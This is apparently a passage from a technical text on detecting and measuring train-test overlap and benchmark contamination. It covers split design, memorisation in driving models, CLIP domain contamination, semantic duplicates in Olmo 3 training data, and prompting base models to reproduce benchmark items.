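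The last step is to measure what overlap remains. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, define a *leakage rate*:

leakage rate = test items with a member of their group in training / all test items.

A random split of their photographs would have a leakage rate of 75%, while their own split has a rate of zero. But any split that keeps groups whole has a rate of zero, so a rate of zero doesn't rule out near-duplicates that the grouping missed. The evaluator should also search the original data for the training item closest to each test item.

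Heavy overlap doesn't always inflate accuracy much. In the same collection, 37% of test photographs have near-duplicates that the split keeps out of training. Lobandi and colleagues found that such overlap raised accuracy by 3.0 points when a model had labelled the test photographs, but by less than 0.1 points when people had. A plausible reason is that a labelling model makes the same mistake on both copies of a photograph, so a classifier that memorises the mistake is marked correct for repeating it.

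### When one group takes in most of the data

Two mazes that differ in one cell are near-duplicates, but a chain of such pairs can lead to a completely different maze. The example maze from the opening section has 14 cells that can be open or blocked. If a dataset contained all 16,384 possible maps and the evaluator linked every pair that differs in one cell, all the maps would form a single group, even those that differ in all 14 cells, and there would be nothing left to test on.

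The dataset doesn't have to be complete for this to happen. If links fall at random, one group starts to dominate once items average more than one link each, and at an average of two it holds about 80% of the items. Real links are more clustered than random ones, so the evaluator needs to check the size of the largest group directly. In the hardware collection, an early version of the grouping put 76,558 product photographs with white backgrounds into one group.

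Combining two kinds of link makes the problem more likely. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, examined six collections of instructions and similar documents. They first linked passages with nearly identical text, then passages from the same document, and then used both kinds of link together.

| Collection | Largest group, similar text | Largest group, same document | Largest group, both |
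|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| The other four | 0.2–1.9% | 0.1–0.9% | 1.5–13.8% |

A stock phrase can link two documents, which puts all their passages in the same group. In Doc2Dial, only about 380 of 31,602 passages are outside the largest group. MyFixit is easier to split, because an evaluator could train on the largest group and test on the rest, though the test set might not be typical of the collection. Linking mazes by both shared maps and shared stretches of route could also produce one very large group.

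To prevent chains, Lobandi and colleagues now pick one photograph as a centre and group it only with ungrouped photographs close to it. This reduced the largest group to 943 photographs. But two nearly identical photographs can fall into different groups, and one may then go into training and the other into the test.

Another remedy is to delete the items that connect the group. More than half of the songs in Araz and colleagues' data (94,000 of 170,000) were in one group. They removed every song in it that reused more than one other song, which broke the group into about 9,000 smaller ones. The dataset lost 23% of its songs, including 13,000 that no longer had links to any others. Araz and colleagues acknowledge that some related songs may now be on opposite sides of the split because the song that connected them is gone.

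*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this fault. The method divides a large group into smaller, densely linked communities and assigns each to training or test. It then deletes every training item that still has a link to a test item. When applied to 11,059 peptides (short chains of amino acids), it removed about a fifth of them.

If near-duplicates are rare, deleting them before splitting is simpler. *GraphInfer-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about networks, did this and lost only 4.0% of its items.

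Lavertu and colleagues also retrained models to see how much the split mattered. The models predicted how well each peptide stops bacterial growth, and the table gives the correlation between predicted and measured values. MMseqs2 is a standard program for grouping similar proteins, but it misses some similar pairs.

| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.60 | 0.66 |
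| Groups from MMseqs2 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Communities, with linked training items deleted | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The neural network's advantage disappears, so overlap can affect which model looks better as well as how good both look. The researchers gave all three splits training sets of the same size, so a smaller training set can't explain the fall, and they attribute it to reduced overlap. However, each split also has different test peptides, so some of the fall may come from a harder test.

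### Testing both models on the same scenes

*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) avoids this problem in a driving study. It uses NAVSIMv1, a benchmark in which a model receives sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and plans the car's path for the next four seconds. The score, out of 100, depends on progress, comfort and safety margins, but leaving the road or causing a collision usually reduces it to zero.

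In the original split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. Removing them would leave only about 1,260 of the 12,146 test scenes. Poh and colleagues instead assigned whole regions of each city to training, validation or test. Every set includes all four cities and rare situations such as roundabouts and drop-off zones. The overlap fell to 0.2%, or about 30 scenes near region borders. The two training sets are almost the same size (85,109 and 83,945 scenes), but the mix of cities changed. Las Vegas's share of the test set, for example, rose from 33.5% to 55.6%.

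They trained four models on each split. Three use cameras, and one of these also uses lidar, which measures distances with lasers. The fourth, Ego-MLP, receives only the car's motion and recent path, so it can't recognise a place. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost when trained on the new split instead of the original.

| Model | Input | Each version on its own test set | Both versions on the same 7,941 scenes |
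|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | cameras and lidar | −2.1 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | cameras | −0.3 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | cameras | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | no sensors | +2.3 | −1.5 |

Neither version trained on any of the 7,941 scenes. Of these, 1,974 are in both test sets, and the rest are in one split's test set and the other's validation set. The researchers didn't use the validation sets to choose between versions. The version from the original split may have trained on other drives through the same places, but the version from the new split did not.

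The comparison on separate test sets hides most of DiffusionDrive's loss because the new test set seems to be easier. Ego-MLP scored 2.3 points higher there, although it can't have benefited from remembering places. Comparing both versions on the same scenes removes differences between the tests, but the versions still have different training data. Ego-MLP's loss of 1.5 points is a rough estimate of the effect of that difference, and subtracting it from DiffusionDrive's 6.1 leaves 4.6 points. The estimate is rough because a model with cameras may be more sensitive to a change in its training data than one without.

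Poh and colleagues therefore also divided the 7,941 scenes by whether a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 m in nearly the same direction. This table shows how far ahead the original version was.

| Model | Places a training drive had passed (6,769 scenes) | Other places (1,172 scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 4.0 | 0.3 |
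| Ego-MLP | 1.6 | 0.8 |

DiffusionDrive's lead almost vanishes at places that no training drive had passed. If the original training data had simply made it a better driver, the lead should have appeared in both columns. Most of the places without a training drive are in Singapore, so the difference could come from the mix of cities, but the pattern is the same within individual cities. In Singapore alone, DiffusionDrive's lead is 6.5 points where a training drive had passed and 0.4 elsewhere.

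The −2.8 for Latent TransFuser comes from about ten Singapore drives by a single vehicle. Without them, the figure is −0.2.

DiffusionDrive also outputs a map of its surroundings, which gives more direct evidence of memorisation. The original version drew roads its cameras couldn't see almost as accurately as visible ones. The retrained version was clearly worse on roads its cameras couldn't see.

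Removing copies of test scenes from the training data would not have prevented this, because training on another drive through the same place helped nearly as much as training on the test scene itself. DiffusionDrive's lead was about 7 points on scenes that only the original version had trained on, and almost the same on new scenes at familiar places.

### Resampling by whole drives

Scenes from one drive aren't independent, so Poh and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole drives. In each of 2,000 rounds, they drew drives at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap between the two versions on those drives. For DiffusionDrive, 95% of the gaps were between 4.65 and 7.58 points. Each round used the same drives for both versions, so the effect of an unusually easy or hard set largely cancelled out.

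This interval reflects variation from the choice of drives but not from training. To measure variation from training, the researchers trained DiffusionDrive three times on each split. Across the nine pairs of models, one from each split, the gap ranged from 5.39 to 6.55 points. DrivoR and Ego-MLP were trained only once per split, so their figures are less certain.

The four models kept the same ranking on the new split, but DiffusionDrive's lead over Latent TransFuser shrank from 6.4 points to 4.2. Gaps between methods can also grow. *Inferring Driving Maps by Deep Learning-based Trail Map Extraction* (Hubbertz, Colling and colleagues, 2025) compares MapTRv2, which draws road maps from camera images, with its own method, which uses recorded vehicle paths. The paper's method led by 56.4 to 53.3 on the original nuScenes split and by 44.6 to 30.5 on Lilja and colleagues' split. The comparison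 isn't quite even, because the paper's method receives paths already driven through the test area.

### Holding out a whole city

A split by region tests a model on new streets in familiar cities, which is an easier test than a new city. When Lilja and colleagues tried both on Argoverse 2, MapTRv2's mean average precision was 65.3 on the original split, 55.2 on new streets and 45.5 on new cities. Their new-city split for nuScenes holds out only districts of Singapore and keeps other parts of Singapore in training, so it doesn't really test a new city.

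Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, also held out a city but reached the opposite conclusion from Poh and colleagues. They removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested the model on Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIMv2, a later version of the benchmark. The model's score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. They also held out two towns from Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark, and the main score stayed at about 61. They concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main reason for the model's performance.

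Another of their experiments measures how much a model benefits from information about a location. On NAVSIMv1, DrivoR scored 93.7 with its cameras and 72.9 without them. It scored 91.1 when the researchers replaced the camera input with stored information from earlier drives at the same location. The dispute is over whether a model learns such information during ordinary training and uses it at test time.

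The two studies tested different kinds of scene. Part of the NAVSIMv2 score comes from recorded scenes, and part from computer-generated views of what the cameras would have captured on a slightly different path. Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment using only recorded scenes. On NAVSIMv1, removing Pittsburgh from training lowered Pittsburgh scores by 10.8 points for DiffusionDrive and 10.6 for Latent TransFuser. Their scores in the other cities fell by less than a point. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. On the recorded part of NAVSIMv2, the two camera-based models lost 19.4 and about 16 points.

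In their reply, Poh and colleagues didn't repeat the Pittsburgh experiment with DrivoR, the model that Löwens and colleagues had tested, or test any model on the generated views. They say it remains open whether memorised places help on those views. Removing a city from the training data also removes examples of its style of road, so the 11-point losses may not come only from memory of particular places.

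The regional split addresses some of these objections because it includes DrivoR and keeps other Pittsburgh streets in training. The original version of DrivoR led by 9.1 points at Pittsburgh places that a training drive had passed and by 1.4 points at others. This is good evidence that DrivoR relies partly on memorised places in recorded scenes.

The 3.7-point rise in Löwens and colleagues' experiment could easily be chance, and chance could also have hidden a moderate fall. The recorded part of the NAVSIMv2 test has only 174 Pittsburgh scenes, from 19 drives. In Poh and colleagues' results on those scenes, the 95% interval for DiffusionDrive's loss runs from 12.0 to 28.9 points.

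### Matching the similarity of a reference dataset

A collection of web images has no streets or regions to hold out, so it is harder to decide what the split should separate. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) took its standard from ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled images, mostly photographs. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions, recognises objects in sketches far better than earlier models trained on ImageNet. But web images include many sketches, and 3.1% of the test sketches had near-copies in LAION, the training set for an open version of CLIP.

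For each test sketch, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that ImageNet image was. For mazes, if the closest map in a reference set differs from a test map in five cells, the evaluator deletes every training map that differs from the test map in four or fewer. Afterwards, no test item is closer to the training data than to the reference set.

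The procedure started with about 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet and removed 8.3 million images (4%). Retraining CLIP from scratch on the remaining images lowered its accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8% but barely changed its accuracy on ordinary photographs (68.7% to 68.3%). A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to recognise about 14% of the sketches. Images very similar to the test sketches therefore account for about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

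A weakness of the match with ImageNet is that it may leave the test set's style in the training data. If a test sketch shows a dog, the procedure deletes the most similar sketches of dogs but may leave sketches of cats and many other things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted this and said they weren't measuring how CLIP would do on a style it had never seen.

A year later, some of the same researchers took up that question in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained a classifier to separate natural images from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. Using the classifier, they found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's most heavily pruned dataset, or more than 11 million, were still renditions. They call this *domain contamination*, meaning that the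 training data contain the style under test but no copies of the test items.

They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and compared it with versions trained on the same number of images from other mixtures.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
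| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP recognised fewer than half as many renditions when it was trained without them. The ratio was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Even 17.8% may be slightly too high. The classifier's threshold allowed about 2% errors, so perhaps a million of the "natural" images were not natural.

The 2024 paper presents this result as a direct challenge to the 2023 one, but the two are compatible. CLIP can recognise most of the same test sketches without having trained on near-copies of them, but it does need to have trained on sketches and similar images. The 2023 result is therefore evidence that CLIP generalises to new sketches, while the 2024 result is evidence against it generalising to new styles.

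### What retraining costs

Retraining repeats the most compute-intensive part of the work, which rescoring avoids. The main results in Poh and colleagues' study needed 16 training runs, because two of the models had three runs on each split. Each CLIP run took several days on a machine with eight high-end processors, and the 2023 study compared seven pruned datasets with its baseline.

Lavertu and colleagues could run ten random repetitions of every split because they trained only a small predictor. Its inputs were descriptions of the peptides produced by a large protein model that stayed fixed. This saves a great deal of computing, but if the protein model had itself trained on some of the test peptides, none of the three splits would have removed that overlap.

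Rescoring takes less compute than retraining and sometimes gives nearly the same answer. When Lavertu and colleagues took a random split and scored the neural network only on the 231 test peptides least like the training data, the correlation was 0.50. Retraining on the strict split gave 0.51. For the linear model, the figures were 0.45 and 0.52, so the agreement isn't reliable. It makes sense to rescore first, and to retrain if an important claim depends on the result.

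An evaluator who has a finished model but not its training data can't retrain it on a disjoint split, and people outside the company that made a commercial language model are usually in this position. Even with the data, a full training run of a very large model may cost too much to repeat for one test. Retraining a smaller model is a possible substitute, but Singh and colleagues found that larger models generally gain more from overlap, so the result may underestimate how much overlap inflates the larger model's score.

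## Testing models whose training data cannot be searched

Outsiders who can't retrain a large language model usually can't search its training text for overlap with the test data either. The text runs to trillions of words, and *Test of Time* (2025) notes that most developers of leading models keep it private, even if they release the model.

Overlap is also likely. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that even if a developer excludes a known benchmark, other people may have copied its questions into new datasets. A model may also pick up the questions by training on another model's output. Outsiders therefore search the few training sets that are public, try to make models recite test items, or write new tests.

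### Matching words

The standard text search compares *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. If G_n(t) is the set of n-grams in a training question t, and G_n(s) is the set in a test question s, their *Jaccard similarity* is

J(t, s) = |G_n(t) ∩ G_n(s)| / |G_n(t) ∪ G_n(s)|.

This is the number of n-grams the questions share, divided by the number that occur in either. For example, with n = 3, "find the shortest route from the start to the goal" and "what is the quickest way from the start to the goal" contain 13 distinct n-grams and share four, so their similarity is 0.31. Their longest shared sequence is six words, so with n = 8 the similarity is zero. A large n misses paraphrases like this one, while a small n matches unrelated questions that share a stock phrase.

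In *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to 9,225 training problems written by GPT-5. They found each problem's highest similarity to any question in a benchmark, then averaged these values. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average was zero. For Humanity's Last Exam, it was 0.00000789 with n = 8 and zero with n = 13. They concluded that contamination was unlikely to explain their model's gains on these benchmarks.

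One complete copy would have raised the average by 1/9,225, or about 0.0001, so the result rules out complete copies. But with two million training problems, the average could be the same even if about 15 were copies. Reporting the highest similarity for each test question is safer. The check also can't rule out rewordings, which GPT-5 could have produced if it had seen the benchmark questions in its own training.

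### Matching meaning

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Evaluators usually compare two embeddings a and b by their *cosine similarity*, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The evaluator flags every pair whose similarity is above some cut-off.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, checked the training data of ReasonRank, a model that ranks documents by relevance, for overlap with BRIGHT. BRIGHT tests whether a system can find the documents needed to answer a question. They first removed every test question with a similarity above 0.99 to a training question. In a separate check, they removed every test question whose correct document was in the training data. The table shows how many questions each check left in four parts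 of BRIGHT.

| Part of BRIGHT | All questions | Left after question check | Left after document check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode (programming) | 142 | 142 | 11 |
| AoPS (competition maths) | 111 | 101 | 17 |
| Biology | 103 | 41 | 103 |
| Psychology | 101 | 101 | 101 |

An evaluator who checked only the questions would have found no overlap in LeetCode, although the training data contained the correct documents for 131 of its 142 questions. One who checked only the documents would have missed the 62 nearly identical questions in biology.

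A similarity cut-off of 0.99 catches little besides near-copies, but a much lower one flags texts that merely share a topic. Neither catches every way an answer can leak. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, searched the public training data of Tabula-8B, a model that predicts missing values in tables. They found word-for-word copies of test records from a dataset on women's employment, on which the model scored 99.6%. They also looked for tables that gave away answers without containing any test record. For instance, a table that pairs dates with weekdays contains the answers to questions about which day those dates fell on.

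### Searching Olmo 3 for the same problems in other words

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much overlap the standard filters miss. They call a training item a *semantic duplicate* of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for duplicates from four benchmarks:

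- MBPP has short Python exercises.
- CodeForces has competitive programming problems.
- MuSR has murder mysteries, each generated from a tree of facts and inferences.
- ZebraLogic has grid puzzles, in which clues determine which person goes with which house, pet and so on.

The search covered a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its later training data, about 260 GB in total. The researchers used embeddings to find the training items most similar to each test item. For MBPP and CodeForces, they then used a language model to judge up to 100 candidates per test item from each of five training datasets, and a stronger model to recheck the matches.

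Every MBPP item and 76% of CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. The search found a code snippet with a Chinese instruction that matched an exercise on sorting a dictionary by value, and a Java program that matched one on reversing the vowels in a word. The researchers found no duplicates of the MuSR mysteries. But Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, an error that its developers have since fixed.

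Standard filters removed few of the semantic duplicates. The best single method, which matches 50-character strings, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The documentation of nine well-known models describes only word-matching filters like these, apart from a semantic method mentioned without details for Gemini 2.5.

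Besides rewordings and translations, the filters miss pairs of different problems that the same algorithm solves. These make up 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training item is to find the largest sum of any stretch in a list of numbers. The same program works for both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a solver still has to notice this. Some evaluators would consider adapting the solution this way a legitimate use of a known method, as in the dispute over shared solution steps.

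The paper describes its figures as lower bounds, partly because the first judge missed many duplicates in a check of 190 hand-labelled pairs. For CodeForces, this is uncertain. The judges confirmed 1,150 pairs out of at least 46,800 candidates, so if they wrongly accepted 1% of the non-duplicates, about 460 of the 1,150 would be false. A check of 190 pairs is too small to rule out an error rate that low. Such errors would affect the MBPP result less, because about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates.

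### Training on duplicates of half a test

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues divided each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or new semantic duplicates of one half (the "seen" items), with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on both halves. This separates three kinds of gain:

- a gain on an item after training on semantic duplicates of that item
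- a gain on an item after training on exact copies of other items
- a gain on an item after training on semantic duplicates of other items.

They call a gain on unseen items *shallow generalization* if it doesn't carry over to a related benchmark. The related benchmarks were TrueDetective for MuSR, the science questions of ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and the programming test HumanEval for MBPP. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Similar items" are the non-duplicate training items with the closest embeddings.

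| Benchmark | Extra training | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | 66 | 66 | 28 |
| MuSR | exact copies | 88 | 87 | 28 |
| MuSR | semantic duplicates | 86–88 | 86–88 | 28–30 |
| MuSR | similar items | – | 65–69 | 25–27 |
| ZebraLogic | none | 37 | 37 | 50 |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 48 | 43 | 50 |
| ZebraLogic | semantic duplicates | 28–39 | 28–37 | 49–51 |
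| ZebraLogic | similar items | – | 23 | – |
| MBPP | none | 46 | 46 | 55 |
| MBPP | exact copies | 63 | 49 | 49 |
| MBPP | semantic duplicates | 55 | 54 | 67 |
| MBPP | similar items | – | 49 | 53 |

Results differed across the three benchmarks. On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on both halves, whether it trained on copies or on rewritten mysteries. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one version lowered the score. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the copied items, while semantic duplicates raised the score on the unseen half by 7 points. If the two scores are independent, that gain is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

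The evidence that the gains were shallow is also mixed. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, so a flat score there is weak evidence, and ARC-Challenge doesn't contain logic puzzles. HumanEval is the best match of the three benchmarks, and the model's score on it rose by 12 points after training on semantic duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues argue that duplication, not similarity, caused the gains, because training on similar items didn't help. But for MuSR, the "similar" items weren't murder mysteries of the same type, since the search had found none. The unseen half is a better comparison. The model had trained on no duplicates of those mysteries, yet it improved on them as much as on the seen ones, probably because it had practised the same type of puzzle and Opus's way of solving it. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions, accuracy reached only about 82%.

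### Duplicates at a realistic rate

A training set made up only of duplicates of half a test is unusual, so the researchers estimated how common duplicates are in practice. For a given MBPP exercise, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of training items were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 items. They then trained three models either on 10,000 ordinary examples or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. The table shows accuracy in percent after ten passes through the data.

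| Model | Half tested | No duplicates | Exact copies | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | seen | 53 | 76 | 69 |
| Olmo 3 7B | unseen | 51 | 51 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B | seen | 60 | 99 | 74 |
| Qwen3-8B | unseen | 59 | 66 | 69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | seen | 62 | 100 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | unseen | 63 | 75 | 75 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The Qwen models got nearly every copied mystery right, but exact copies didn't help more than semantic duplicates on the unseen half. Olmo's gain is the least certain because it was absent after five passes, and about half of the final gap comes from the version without duplicates getting worse.

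The rate is realistic for elementary Python exercises, which people often post online. It is less realistic for MuSR, because the search found no duplicates of its mysteries, and for CodeForces problems, whose duplicates were much rarer. The results show that a modest number of semantic duplicates can raise a small model's score. They don't show how much duplicates inflate the scores of larger models with private training data, and the paper warns against reading them as debunking language models' abilities.

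### Making a model reproduce the test

When the training set is private, an evaluator can instead try to get the model to write out test items. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, did this in November 2026 with four public base models, which continue a text and haven't yet had chat training. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models continued with other questions from the same test, in the original order, with the right answers. One model reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a HumanEval problem.

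Qin and colleagues compared the output with the rest of the test set, leaving out anything in the prompt. They ignored differences in capital letters and spacing, but not rewordings, and defined three levels of match:

- L1 requires the whole question.
- L2 also requires any answer options, passage or public examples that go with it.
- L3 also requires the reference answer or program.

The researchers ran the test on 20 benchmarks. The next table gives the percentage of items reproduced at L3 on four of them, and each model's average score over all 20. The last column gives what the researchers call the Anti-Hack score, which counts every reproduced item as wrong.

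| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA-Main | Average score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 34.6 | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0 | 5.1 | 0 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last on the Anti-Hack score, which marks reproduced items wrong. This is strong evidence that its training data contained much of these tests, but the score isn't an estimate of its ability. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ERNIE's score drops from 91% to 17%. If we remove the reproduced items instead, it solved about 86% of the rest (17.2/19.9). Removing them from GPQA-Main, a set of science questions, lowers its score from 59% to 50%. The other three models scored 48–51% on the full GPQA-Main test, so ERNIE's lead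 on the science questions disappears.

The matching level can also change the result greatly. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval, but some of its reference programs differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of HumanEval+ items at L2 but only 6.1% at L3.

A model can match a test item without having seen it in training. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that reads one sentence can often write the other. All four models reproduced 13–14% of it, which the researchers don't count as leakage.

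A similar test works on agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Qin and colleagues got Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. On 34 of 66 tasks, it listed rules that appear only in the hidden grading tests, according to an automatic judge. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on six. For one task on harmonising a melody, K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. It could have guessed them, since vocal ranges are fairly standard in choral music, but guessing is a poor explanation for the large difference between the two models.

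### When a model reproduces nothing

A model that fails to reproduce a test item may still have seen it in training. It may have learned the answer but not the exact wording, or it may need a different prompt. On some benchmarks, Qin and colleagues' output limits also left room for only a few further questions. And a model trained only on a reworded or translated item can't recite the original wording, although the MuSR experiments suggest that such training can raise its score.

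Contamination is harder to detect in reasoning models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that many detection methods assume that a contaminated model has memorised samples, which may not be true of reasoning models. Developers also keep the reasoning used in training private, so detection methods can use only the questions and answers.

Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, tested detection methods on known leaks. They chose 600 questions that a model had got wrong, trained it on 300 of them for ten passes, and checked whether each method could tell those 300 from the rest. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that had leaked with the share of leaked questions that were flagged.

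| Method | F1 on MMLU | F1 on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate the answer options | 82–88% | 96–100% |
| Check whether the original order of options is the most probable | 79–85% | 78–96% |
| Answer from the last seven words of the question | 51–69% | 61–71% |

Flagging every question would give an F1 of 67%, so the seven-word method is close to useless. Regenerating the options worked best overall and needs only the model's written output. But ten passes over 300 questions probably leave a much stronger trace than one appearance among trillions of words, so these figures likely overstate how well the methods detect ordinary leaks.

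Option-guessing tests can also give false alarms. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied one to newly written questions. Models guessed the missing options much less often than on established benchmarks, but still got some right. The paper suggests that some questions follow a pattern that gives the next option away.

### Drawing a new test

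An evaluator can avoid searching the training data for test items by generating new ones after the model has finished training. *BeyondBench* (2025) does this for algorithmic problems. A program generates as many problems as the evaluator wants, and a solver either confirms that each has a single solution or lists all its solutions.

For mazes, the evaluator should first decide how many to generate at each grid size, wall density and shortest-route length, and how many should need a detour. They should fix these numbers before seeing any results, so that they can't choose a mixture that suits the model. The program then generates mazes from new random seeds until it has filled every category, and a search algorithm confirms the route lengths. If the public test has the same mixture, its scores can be compared with those on the new mazes. The new mazes should stay private, since they could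 end up in the next model's training data if published.

A fresh test rules out copied instances, apart from chance repeats on small maps, which can be caught by comparing canonical forms with any public set. The templates may still be familiar, because a new batch from a familiar generator is still in-distribution. Practice on other mysteries of the same type raised accuracy on unseen MuSR mysteries by about 20 points. Showing that a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of problem therefore also requires a new structure or a renaming test.

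The gap between a model's scores on public and fresh items roughly estimates how much familiarity raised the public score. *Test of Time* describes a version of this comparison that uses questions published before and after a model's training cut-off. It also reports that earlier studies consistently found lower scores on generated variants of benchmark questions. Small gaps are hard to detect. With 500 items in each set and a success rate near 80%, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points.

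In a recent example, Qin and colleagues ran two models on DeepSWE, a public set of software-engineering tasks, and on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of those tasks.

| Model | Public tasks | Changed tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

These gaps are too large to dismiss as noise, since each score has a standard error of at most about 5 points and both versions share the same underlying tasks. However, the gaps may overstate the effect of familiarity, because the changed tasks are edited public tasks rather than new draws from the same source, and the edits may have made them harder.

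### Ranking the methods

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of model access and stages of training. Some methods can still establish more than others, and this ranking is for an outsider who wants to know whether a private model can solve new problems.

| Rank | Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
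|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fresh test with size and difficulty fixed in advance | The model solves instances it can't have copied | Whether it has practised the same template |
| 2 | Gap between fresh and public items | Roughly how much familiarity raised the public score | Whether the two sets are equally hard |
| 3 | Exact reproduction of items missing from the prompt | The training data very probably contained those items | How much they raised the score, and whether the model saw other items |
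| 4 | Search of an open training set by embedding, with a judge | That training set contains equivalent problems | Whether a private training set does too |
| 5 | Guessing options or their order | Grounds for suspicion | Whether the model saw the item or guessed well |
| 6 | N-gram search that finds nothing | The searched text has no long verbatim matches | Paraphrases, translations and all unsearched text |

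Fine-tuning experiments like those on Olmo 3 complement these methods by measuring how much a known amount of overlap raises a score, but only for the model and benchmark tested.

If the question is whether a developer trained on the test, the best evidence is that the model can reproduce test items exactly. Results on a fresh test are much weaker evidence, because a model can do well on the new problems even if its training data included all the old ones.
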